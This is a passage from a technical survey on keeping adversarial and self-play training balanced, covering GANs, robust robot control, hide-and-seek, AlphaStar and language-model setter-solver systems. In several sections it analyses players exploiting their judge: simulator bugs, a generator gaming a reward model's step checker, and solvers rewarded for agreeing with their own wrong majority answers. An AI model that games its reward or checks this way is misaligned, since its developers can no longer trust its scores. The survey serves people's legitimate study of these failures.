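| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
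| Gradient penalty, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Gradient penalty, bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of objects and animals. Giving the discriminator and generator separate learning rates worked better every time, but which rate should be higher varied. The discriminator learned three times as fast as the generator with the gradient penalty, but 5 to 50 times more slowly than the generator in the DCGAN runs.

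Heusel and colleagues argue that the DCGAN results don't contradict their theory, because the same learning rate can disturb the two players by different amounts. But the proof gives little practical guidance if the player that is faster in theory can need the lower rate in practice. They had to search for suitable rates in each experiment.

Separate rates also don't stop the spiral in the xy game. If the players use step sizes a and b, every step multiplies bx² + ay² by 1 + ab, so they still spiral outwards, but the spiral is elliptical instead of circular. The theorem doesn't cover this game because y has no best response to a fixed x. If x stays at 1, a larger y is always better. Heusel and colleagues demonstrated their rule on a toy game in which each player has a best response.

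### Limiting what the discriminator can see

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits the information the discriminator gets about each image. The discriminator converts the image into a noisy code and uses only that code to decide whether the image is real or generated. For each image, the method measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of its code and a fixed bell curve. If the divergence is zero for every image, the codes all follow the same distribution and reveal nothing about the images. The average divergence must not exceed a limit, I_c.

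When real and generated images are equally common, the discriminator needs one bit of information to classify every image correctly. A limit below one bit therefore makes perfect classification impossible. It also forces the codes for real and generated images to overlap, so the generator still gets a gradient.

Arjovsky and Bottou had suggested adding noise to the images, but the right amount is hard to choose. Adding noise to an internal layer instead lets the discriminator learn to make its signals so large that the noise hardly matters. The bottleneck limits information directly, so enlarging the signals this way would exceed the limit.

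Most of the experiments used a simulated humanoid that learned to imitate a recording of human movement. The discriminator compared its poses with the recording. The average error in the joint angles, in radians, was:

| Restriction on the discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 |
| Noise on its input | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
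| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Each figure averages three runs, and some differences, such as the one between noise and the bottleneck on the backflip, are no larger than the variation between runs. The improvement on the dance is much clearer. Peng and colleagues think the two restrictions complement each other because the bottleneck prevents gradients from vanishing and the penalty prevents them from exploding. But in image generation, combining the bottleneck with spectral normalization, another way of limiting the discriminator's steepness, tended to make training diverge.

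### Constraints that adjust themselves

A fixed constraint can be too tight early in training and too loose later. Several GAN methods therefore measure the state of the game and adjust the constraint every few updates.

Peng and colleagues enforce their information limit with a multiplier, β. The discriminator pays a cost of β × (KL − I_c), and β changes after each update:

β ← max(0, β + α × (KL − I_c))

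The imitation experiments used a limit I_c of 0.5 and a step size α of 0.00001. If the measured divergence is 2.5, it exceeds the limit by 2, so β rises by 0.00002, or by 0.02 over 1,000 such updates. If the divergence falls to 0.3, β decreases by 0.000002 per update, but never below zero. In tests with a fixed β, small values had little effect, while large ones sped up learning at first but led to worse final results. The adjustable β did best overall.

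Berthelot, Schumm and Metz (2017), in *BEGAN*, control the balance between the two players' losses. Their discriminator compresses an image into a short code and tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct real images accurately and generated ones badly, while the generator learns to make images that it reconstructs well. Let L(x) be the average reconstruction error on real images and L(G) the error on generated ones. The discriminator minimises L(x) − k × L(G), and k changes as follows:

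k ← k + 0.001 × (γ × L(x) − L(G))

The target ratio γ is the desired value of L(G) / L(x), where L(G) is the error on generated images and L(x) is the error on real ones. The weight k starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5, L(x) is 0.20 and L(G) is 0.06. The target for L(G) is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the generator is ahead. k therefore rises by 0.00004, and the discriminator's training gives slightly more weight to opposing the generator. If L(G) is 0.16 instead, k falls by 0.00006 and the training gives this slightly less weight.

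To test the rule, Berthelot and colleagues weakened one player at a time by reducing the size of its code or its random input. Training stayed stable in both cases, although a weaker discriminator led to worse images. When the target, γ, was 0.3, the generated faces looked too uniform. At higher values they were more varied but had more visible flaws. Choosing a balance between the players may therefore also affect what kind of work they produce.

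*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) studies discriminators that memorise a small training set. In its experiments, the discriminator came to rely on a handful of features, and the generator could then score well with images that otherwise made no sense. The generator was exploiting its judge, even though the discriminator was still learning.

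Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation, randomly rotates, shifts, recolours or otherwise alters images before the discriminator sees them. It treats real and generated images alike and applies each alteration with probability p. To decide whether p should change, it takes the sign of the discriminator's raw score, +1 for "real" and −1 for "generated", and averages it over recent real training images:

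r = average of sign(D(x))

p rises by a fixed amount when r is above 0.6 and falls by the same amount when r is below 0.6. An r of 0.6 means that the discriminator accepts 80% of the real training images. r is checked every 256 images, and p can go from 0 to 1 in about 500,000 images, so each change is roughly 0.0005. For example, if the discriminator accepts 220 of 256 real images, r is (220 − 36) / 256 ≈ 0.72, and p might rise from 0.3000 to 0.3005.

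The alterations make the discriminator's task harder without changing what the generator should learn. Suppose the method rotates each image with probability p = 0.8, choosing equally among 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Of the real images, 40% then appear upright and 20% in each other position. The generator can match this pattern only by making upright images. If p were 1, all four positions would be equally common, and training would no longer favor upright images. Karras and colleagues found that such leaks, in which the generator learns to produce altered images, were unlikely as long as p stayed below 0.8.

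The best fixed p varied greatly with the amount of data. Strong alterations helped with 2,000 training images, but every kind did harm with 140,000. The automatic rule outperformed the best fixed value found by a search and made good results possible with a few thousand images. But the rule does not cap p at a safe level. With only 2,000 images, it kept raising p until the method altered images almost all the time, and FID began to worsen once p passed about 0.5.

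*Deceive D* (2021) uses a similar signal to control a different handicap. It presents some generated images to the discriminator as real, and does so more often as the discriminator overfits. The amount of deception is adaptive because too much could damage the discriminator's basic ability to tell real images from generated ones.

### From discriminators to language models

GAN training still depends on such practical remedies. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) lists extra discriminator updates, regularization and alternative generator losses among the usual methods, and notes that none solves the game exactly.

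Some of these methods would be hard to apply to a debate judge. The training program has a record of which images the generator made, so it can automatically give the discriminator a correct label for every image. The discriminator keeps learning from these labels, whereas a frozen judge gets no labels and is not updated.

Holding back an accurate discriminator makes sense because its verdicts are right but give the generator little information. A debate judge that the players can fool needs to become more accurate instead. Gradient penalties also have no obvious equivalent in debate, since the players learn from verdicts on whole texts rather than from the slope of the judge's output.

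Language-model developers can borrow more from work on image generators when the judge trains on labelled examples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this with a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution and not just the final answer. A generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematics solution so that it is wrong but looks right, and the reward model then decides whether the step is correct.

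The reward model earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns +1 if it writes an incorrect step that the reward model accepts, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the new step is correct by comparing it with the reference solution, including the names, numbers and order of operations. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator.

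Both players start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and each trains for five updates while the other stays frozen. Juneja and colleagues restrict both in the same way, with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs. To counteract cycling, they also use optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which moves each player by twice its current gradient minus its previous one. This partly anticipates the opponent's movement. In the xy game with h = 0.5, eight steps of this method reduce the distance from equilibrium from 1 to 0.40, while ordinary simultaneous steps increase it to 2.44.

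The paper's proof that training with these restrictions converges to an equilibrium has a gap. The KL penalty and the bonus stabilise each player against a fixed opponent. That is enough in a zero-sum game, because the players' effects on each other cancel out in the relevant calculation. This game is not zero-sum, so the restrictions would also have to outweigh those effects. The proof also concerns the players' strategies rather than the weights of their networks. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues say they do not claim to find the equilibrium.

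When used to guide other language models through mathematics problems, the reward model raised accuracy by a reported average of 3.4 points over the strongest competing reward model. That figure may be unreliable, because one published average, 72.6 for a competing method with Gemma-3-27B, doesn't match the five scores beside it, which have an unweighted mean of 79.9. Using unweighted means, the gains over that method are 1.8 to 2.9 points across the four main models. The adversarially trained model did no better than that method on new problems from the benchmark used in training. Its advantage came from other benchmarks, which would be expected if the generator had exposed it to a wider range of errors.

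The program that checks the steps may be the weak point. If the generator rewords a correct step so heavily that the program marks it as wrong, and the reward model rightly accepts it, the generator earns a point and the reward model loses one. The generator could then score by using unusual wording instead of subtle errors, and the reward model would learn to reject correct steps.

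## Robots and video games: limits on force, actions, time and opponents

In a simulated world, a physics simulator or the rules of a video game determine who wins based only on what the players do, so a player can't win by persuading a judge. But one player can still become too strong for the other to learn from, and players still exploit errors in the simulator. Developers have responded by limiting how much force a player can use, how often it can act, when it can move and which opponents it faces.

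### Forces on a simulated robot

A robot that learns to walk in simulation may fall over on a real floor with different friction. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such mismatches as extra forces on the robot. They train a controller, which moves the robot, in a zero-sum game against an adversary that pushes the robot at chosen points. The two take turns training, starting with the controller, and each stays fixed while the other trains.

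The main setting is the maximum force the adversary can apply. The adversary looks for the situations in which the controller does worst, so raising the limit shifts training towards worse outcomes. A limit of zero is equivalent to ordinary training. If the limit is very high, the controller trains mostly on extreme situations and learning becomes unstable. A strong enough adversary can prevent the controller from ever succeeding.

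Suppose a controller has to hold a block in place and can push with at most 10 newtons. An adversary limited to 1 newton hardly changes the task. An adversary limited to 8 newtons forces the controller to react quickly and in the right direction. With a limit of 12 newtons, the adversary can move the block whatever the controller does, so the controller learns nothing if its reward depends only on success.

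Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward that the best controller from each kind of training earned with no adversary present.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
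| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, the average score was higher with adversarial training, although the best swimmer and hopper were about 1% worse. The adversarially trained controllers also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction. All the tests were in simulation. Pinto and colleagues explain what happens when the limit is too high or too low but plot no results for different limits, so the paper is little help in choosing one.

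The limit also determines which disturbances a controller has trained against. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains adversarial methods with a limit of ±5 in one experiment and ±2.5 in another. Its tests include a force of 6, which is outside both ranges.

### Rewarding regret instead of failure

A force limit is easy to state, but some adversaries have powers that are harder to restrict. For example, an adversary that designs a maze for the other player can seal off the exit with a few walls, and it has an incentive to do so if it is rewarded when the player fails.

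*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) changes the designer's reward instead. Its method, PAIRED, adds a second player. The original player (the protagonist) and the new one (the antagonist) each attempt the same environment, and the designer's reward is the difference between their results:

regret = antagonist's payoff − protagonist's payoff

The designer learns to maximise regret and the protagonist learns to minimise it. In the following invented example, payoffs run from 0 to 1.

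| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Designer's reward for failure | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Very easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If a maze designer is rewarded when the protagonist fails, it does best by making the maze impossible. Rewarding it for regret, the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, removes that incentive because both players fail an impossible maze. The designer then does best with a maze that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves on such mazes, the regret shrinks and the designer has to find new ones.

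In theory, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible player, but PAIRED has to estimate it from an antagonist that is still learning. If both players fail a hard but solvable maze, the measured regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for building it. Developers therefore don't have to set a limit by hand, but the method depends on how well the antagonist plays.

The same reward could in principle replace the force limit in robot training. An adversary that pushed hard enough to topple every controller would earn nothing, because a second controller would fall too. Developers who train one language model to set tasks for another also face the problem of impossible tasks.

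### A head start in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI limited one side's time. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, and with boxes and ramps that players can drag and lock in place. At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward.

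A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. This preparation phase gives the hiders time to rearrange their surroundings, which would be much harder with seekers already chasing them. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams developed six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
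| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | After another 75 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | After another 10 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | After 380 million in total |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Later |

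Each new strategy gave the other team something to learn, so the advantage could shift between teams without any change to the rules. The last defence only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. A longer preparation phase would presumably help small teams, but it would also give teams of three more time than they need.

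### Exploits of the simulator

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked away the ramps. Riding a box, which they call box surfing, was possible because players move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were standing on a box. If a player also gripped the box, the two moved together. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that it didn't know its environment supported some of the strategies.

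This is adjudicator exploitation with a program as the adjudicator. The seekers won by moving in a way that real physics forbids, since nobody can push along the box they are standing on. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other tricks from the same project. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away with a box endlessly.

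To stop players from running away, the designers deducted 10 points from any player that strayed too far outside the play area, as much as the hiders can earn in ten steps. They left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to prevent it by locking the boxes. In the debate experiments, the generator had no comparable way to stop a critic from using emphatic language. An exploit may therefore do less harm when the opponent has an action that blocks it.

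A program is also easier to repair than a judge, because a developer can rewrite the faulty rule. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the rewards may not reveal it. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the players locked, which revealed most changes of strategy. They list building environments without such unwanted behaviour as a problem for future research.

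### Constraints that players exploit

In one variant of the game, the hiders exploited their head start. The seekers earned points by collecting food, the hiders lost the same number of points, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 100 of 200 steps. During that time, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

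Changing a penalty for going near the walls didn't stop the hiders from pushing the seekers into the corner. When the penalty applied to the hiders throughout the game, they stayed in the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box. The strategy took twice as long to emerge but still worked. A rule against moving the seekers during preparation would have been more direct.

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated drones with nets to catch a fourth. The evader soon learned to fly close to the arena walls, which the pursuers avoided because they were penalised for leaving the arena. The researchers then added a penalty for approaching the walls that applied only to the evader. This confined it to a central space of 12 × 12 × 6 metres, about 5% of the volume of the 32 × 32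 × 16 metre arena.

The pursuers then exploited the new boundary by driving the evader towards the edge of its space and positioning themselves on the assumption that it wouldn't cross. A player can learn to rely on its opponent's constraints.

Gavin and Bronz also don't reward either side when the other crashes, since a player could otherwise win by forcing crashes instead of catching or escaping. They still penalize each side for its own crashes.

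### Limits on actions and attention in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and command hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the most successful earlier programs relied on superhuman abilities, such as taking tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewing the whole map at once. Human players lack these abilities, and the game's designers took human limits into account.

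The researchers therefore limited their system, AlphaStar, to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. AlphaStar also has to move a camera around the map to see some details of enemy units and to carry out certain actions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that professional players approved these conditions.

Both limits apply to every version of AlphaStar, so they don't balance one AI player against another, but they do affect what the players learn. A much lower action limit made the system considerably weaker, but a higher limit also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a player with more actions may focus on refining its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. They compared action limits on one map, with one pairing of the game's three races and much shorter training than the final system had, so the best limit could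 be different at full scale.

### Choosing stronger and weaker opponents

In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so a player that trains only against its latest version may cycle through them. Image generators and discriminators can cycle in a similar way. Training equally against every earlier version helps prevent this but wastes games on opponents the player already beats almost every time.

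AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play instead. The system stores frozen copies of earlier players and estimates how often the learner beats each one. It then chooses opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is the learner's chance of beating B and the sum runs over all the available opponents C. Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of f:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ

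f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest, and a larger k makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents of about the same strength. For example, with k = 2 and three opponents:

| Learner's chance of winning | Share of games, equal choice | Share with f_hard | Share with f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 65% |
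| 10% | 33% | 76% | 23% |

With f_hard, the learner can't raise its average by beating weak players and ignoring a rare strategy that defeats it. For struggling players, AlphaStar instead uses f_var, the variance of a win-or-loss result, which is largest when a win and a loss are equally likely.

The stored opponents come from a league of players with different training goals. Main agents, which try to beat everyone, play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players chosen with the formula. They play the other 15% against past main agents they can no longer beat and players that once exploited them.

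Main exploiters play only against main agents and look for weaknesses in them. League exploiters play against all past players and look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. The system periodically resets exploiters to a model trained on human games, which encourages them to find new attacks. Their purpose is to make the main agents harder to exploit, so they don't have to defend well themselves.

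In smaller test runs, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540 Elo, a scale based on results between players. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The main agents trained on a mixture of self-play and games against prioritised opponents. A player trained only by ordinary self-play reached a similar rating, 1,519, despite forgetting more about how to beat its past versions. Its lowest win rate against them averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

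The full AlphaStar league trained 12 players at once for 44 days, using 32 specialised processors for each player, and stored almost 900 versions of them. The final system ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that its opponents didn't know who they were playing, so the ranking doesn't measure how well a person could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

Prioritising opponents doesn't require a league of that size. Gavin and Bronz trained their drones in about five and a half hours on a single computer. They set half of the games against the latest opponent and used the formula, with f(x) = (1 − x)², to choose opponents for the rest. Training switched to the other side once the current one did well enough against all its stored opponents, which also limited how far either side could get ahead.

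They compared these pursuers with two other groups, one trained against a fixed, programmed evader and one trained only against the latest learning evader. Each pairing played 10,000 games.

| Pursuers' training | Caught evader from ordinary self-play | Caught evader from prioritised training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evader | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader only | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Prioritised evaders | 93.3% | 88.4% |

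The right-hand column favours the prioritised pursuers, because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. The other column is stronger evidence, because the self-play pursuers had trained against the self-play evader and still caught it only about half the time, while the prioritised pursuers caught it in 93% of games. But training against prioritised opponents doesn't lead to even results. The best evader escaped the prioritised pursuers in only 3.4% of games, and another 8.2% ended in crashes. This lopsided score may be fair, since three pursuers were chasing one evader in a small space.

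*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) gives less support for storing old opponents. The researchers trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines. It can turn them slightly so that the front one disturbs the air less for the one behind. An adversary falsifies the sensor readings by up to 4 metres per second for wind speed and 10 degrees for wind direction, and can change each error by at most a tenth of its maximum at a time.

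The researchers compared three ways of choosing opponents. In the "Arms Race", each new player trained only against the latest opponent, whose weights stayed fixed. In "Synthetic Self Play", each new controller trained against opponents picked at random from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. In "Self-Play", both players trained at the same time, and the adversary came to dominate.

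One Arms Race controller performed best overall. Under the worst attack, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while a controller trained with random sensor noise produced 39% less. But the Arms Race led to forgetting, and one generation of the controller could no longer work properly with accurate sensors.

This is weak evidence against using a pool of past opponents. Quick and colleagues picked the strongest controller from several generations of each method, and they warn that different random seeds would almost certainly change the results. The dominance in Self-Play may also have other causes. That method ran one simulation at a time while the others ran six, and an error of 4 metres per second is more than half the true wind speed of 6 to 7 metres per second. The researchers used the same error limits throughout, so the study doesn't show whether a weaker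 adversary would have kept the simultaneous game balanced.

### Two sides with different tasks

A game can remain unequal even when opponents are chosen well. In Tablut, an old Nordic board game, 16 attackers try to capture a king while eight defenders help him reach a corner. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a self-play program for chess, shogi and Go, to this game. AlphaZero uses one network to suggest moves and predict the winner for both sides. This suits chess, where both sides have the same pieces and the same goal, but in Tablut the same output would have to learn two different tasks.

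Lees and Matiisen gave each side its own output layers, or heads, for moves and predictions. Both sides share the rest of the network, which can learn features useful to either, such as which pieces are under threat. This sharing also means the two roles can still interfere with each other. They didn't train a version with a single pair of heads shared by both sides, so the benefit of separate heads is unknown.

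The program still lost the ability to beat its earlier versions. Lees and Matiisen reduced the problem by rotating the board at random and keeping twice as many past games for training, then by playing a quarter of new games against earlier versions. Each step improved the final rating.

For the first 75 rounds of training, the program won about 70–80% of its games against earlier versions, as either attacker or defender. By round 100, it won 86% as the attacker but only 52% as the defender. When it played itself, the attacker won about 65% of the time.

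The rules may favour the attacker, or defence may be harder to learn, and the researchers ran no separate test to tell these apart. The shared layers may also cause interference. A developer could freeze the attacker and train only a separate copy of the defender. If the defender soon recovered, the rules alone would probably not explain the imbalance, although the defender might only have found a weakness in that particular attacker.

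## Task setters and solvers: rewarding difficulty without impossibility

In asymmetric self-play, one role sets tasks and the other tries to solve them. If the setter is rewarded when the solver fails, it does best by setting impossible tasks. PAIRED's regret reward was meant to stop a maze designer from doing the same. To discourage this, developers can make the setter do each task first, change its reward, or filter the tasks before training.

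### A setter that does the task first

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, let two players, Alice and Bob, control the same simulated body in turn. Alice sets a task by acting for a while and then stopping. In the repeat version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the reverse version, he starts from that state and has to undo what she did. Their rewards depend on time:

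Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take, and γ scales the rewards. If Bob fails, t_B is the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps, γ is 1, and Bob fails. Alice earns 70 − 10 = 60 if she took 10 steps, and 50 − 30 = 20 if she took 30. She therefore gets the most reward by setting the simplest task that Bob can't yet complete.

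Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable environment, this game can settle only when Bob takes the shortest route between any two states. If he were slower on some task, Alice could earn a reward by setting it. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later slowed his learning, because she never set long journeys. When Alice learned too, she started with short journeys and gradually lengthened them.

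In the repeat version, Alice's demonstration proves that the task is possible. It doesn't prove this in the reverse version, because she could do something that nobody can undo, so the method needs an environment in which most actions are reversible. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that Bob can learn from Alice's actions even when he fails, so a loss still gives him a training signal.

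### Rewards based on the solver's success rate

A language model can write problems it can't solve, some of which may have no solution. Recent systems therefore have the solver attempt each problem several times and base the setter's reward on s, the share of attempts that succeed.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the setter a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but no reward if all attempts fail or all succeed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1 − s, but gives no reward for problems the solver never solves or for the easiest 30% of each batch, and multiplies the result by a quality score. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − s without exceptions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has no answer key, so it replaces s with p, the share of answers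 that match the solver's most common answer, and sets the reward to 1 − 2|p − ½|.

| Setter's reward when s (or p) is | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bailey and colleagues, before the quality score and outside the easiest 30% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pu and colleagues | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, using p | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

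Zhao's and Bailey's rules give no reward for impossible tasks. Pu's rule gives them the maximum reward, so it depends on a separate filter. The zero in the bottom row is misleading, because p is the share of answers that match the most common one, and that answer always matches itself, so p can never be 0. If ten answers are all different, p is 0.1 and the setter still earns 0.2. If the answers to an impossible question split evenly between two options, the setter earns the full reward.

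The rule in *Absolute Zero* seems to favour tasks that the solver can only just solve, but random variation weakens this incentive. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability s, the setter's average reward is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ − s

With eight attempts, a task that the solver solves 1% of the time earns only 0.07 on average, because all eight attempts usually fail. The average reward peaks at about 0.65, for tasks with a true success rate of about 26%. A solvable task that is still too hard also earns nothing, as can happen in PAIRED.

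### Python as the adjudicator

In *Absolute Zero*, one model both sets and solves programming puzzles built from a program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. Python calculates the right output and checks the solver's answer. Any input that produces the given output is accepted. A program written by the solver must work on both the half of the examples it saw and the half that was hidden.

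Before a task enters training, the system runs its program in Python to confirm that it works and returns something. It also rejects programs that use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it never trained on mathematics problems. Its overall average was 50.4, 1.8 points higher than the best competing model, which had trained on human-selected problems.

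### A majority vote as the answer key

*R-Zero* applies the same idea to mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which Python can't check directly. The setter and solver start as copies of one base model but have separate weights, and each trains while the other stays frozen. During its training, the setter loses reward for near-duplicate questions, in proportion to their share of the batch. It then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver trains on a question only if three to seven of its ten answers match the label.

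With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0 when the setter received no training. Removing the difficulty filter lowered the mathematics score by 1.7 points and the general reasoning score by 4.5. Removing the repetition penalty lowered them by 3.3 and 2.4 points, respectively.

The gains did not last. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first iteration, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations and then got worse. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the labels were correct in the first iteration and that the share dropped as the questions became harder.

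Suppose three out of ten answers are right, five give the same wrong number, and two give other wrong numbers. The most common wrong number becomes the label. Because half the answers match it, p is 0.5, so the setter earns the maximum reward and the question passes the filter. Training then makes that wrong answer more common and the right one rarer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

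This exploits the adjudicator, because the solver gets more reward for agreeing with itself without getting better at mathematics. The setter does not correct the error, because its reward depends on the same votes. Once the solver consistently gives the same wrong answer, p approaches 1, and the setter stops getting rewarded for that question and moves on to others. The setter can also get the full reward for an ambiguous question, such as "How many even numbers are there between 2 and 10?", because p is 0.5 if half of the solver's answers include the endpoints and half do not.

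Huang and colleagues argue that their filter removes many ambiguous questions because answers to them often disagree, but it would keep this one. The filter also accepts labels that match only three of ten answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that GRPO makes such labels particularly influential. If a share f of the answers matches the label, and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, each matching answer has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). This is 1.53 when three of ten match, but only 0.65 when seven do. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a clear and large majority.

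A solver's attempts can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) used programs to create video questions with known answers, then compared those answers with the majority vote in 7,420 groups of eight attempts. The vote was wrong in 52.5% of groups. In 14.8% of all groups, all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. *R-Zero*'s upper limit would remove these unanimous errors, but a filter that keeps only confident majorities would let them through.

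Taking more votes gives a more stable estimate of the solver's most common answer but doesn't make that answer correct. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Almost none of those majority answers were correct. During training, the model's answers became nearly unanimous while its validation accuracy fell to zero.

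Adding a learning verifier doesn't help if its reward also depends on agreement. *Sci-CoE* (2026) explains that the verifier can then settle on trivial tests that almost every solution passes, such as whether the answer has the right format. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the setter when several solvers disagree. This could expose mistakes particular to one solver, but not errors that all the solvers share.

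### A gate that keeps bad tasks out of training

Pu and colleagues tested whether the reward or the choice of training tasks matters more. Their setter writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Qwen3-4B-Base plays both roles. A filter between the setter and the training pool, called the data gate, admits a task only if the program runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task the system can read enters the pool.

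The rewards also varied. In some versions, the solver earned 1 for an answer that matched Python's output. In others, it earned the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the answer being scored. The setter earned 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, and success meant matching either Python's output or the output the setter had claimed, depending on the version.

To find out whether ambiguous Python programs caused the failures, they repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations on integers. In this language, every valid program has exactly one output. The accuracies after training were:

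| Setter's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Execution | On | 71% | 61% |
| Execution | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Execution | Execution | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Execution | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Execution | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
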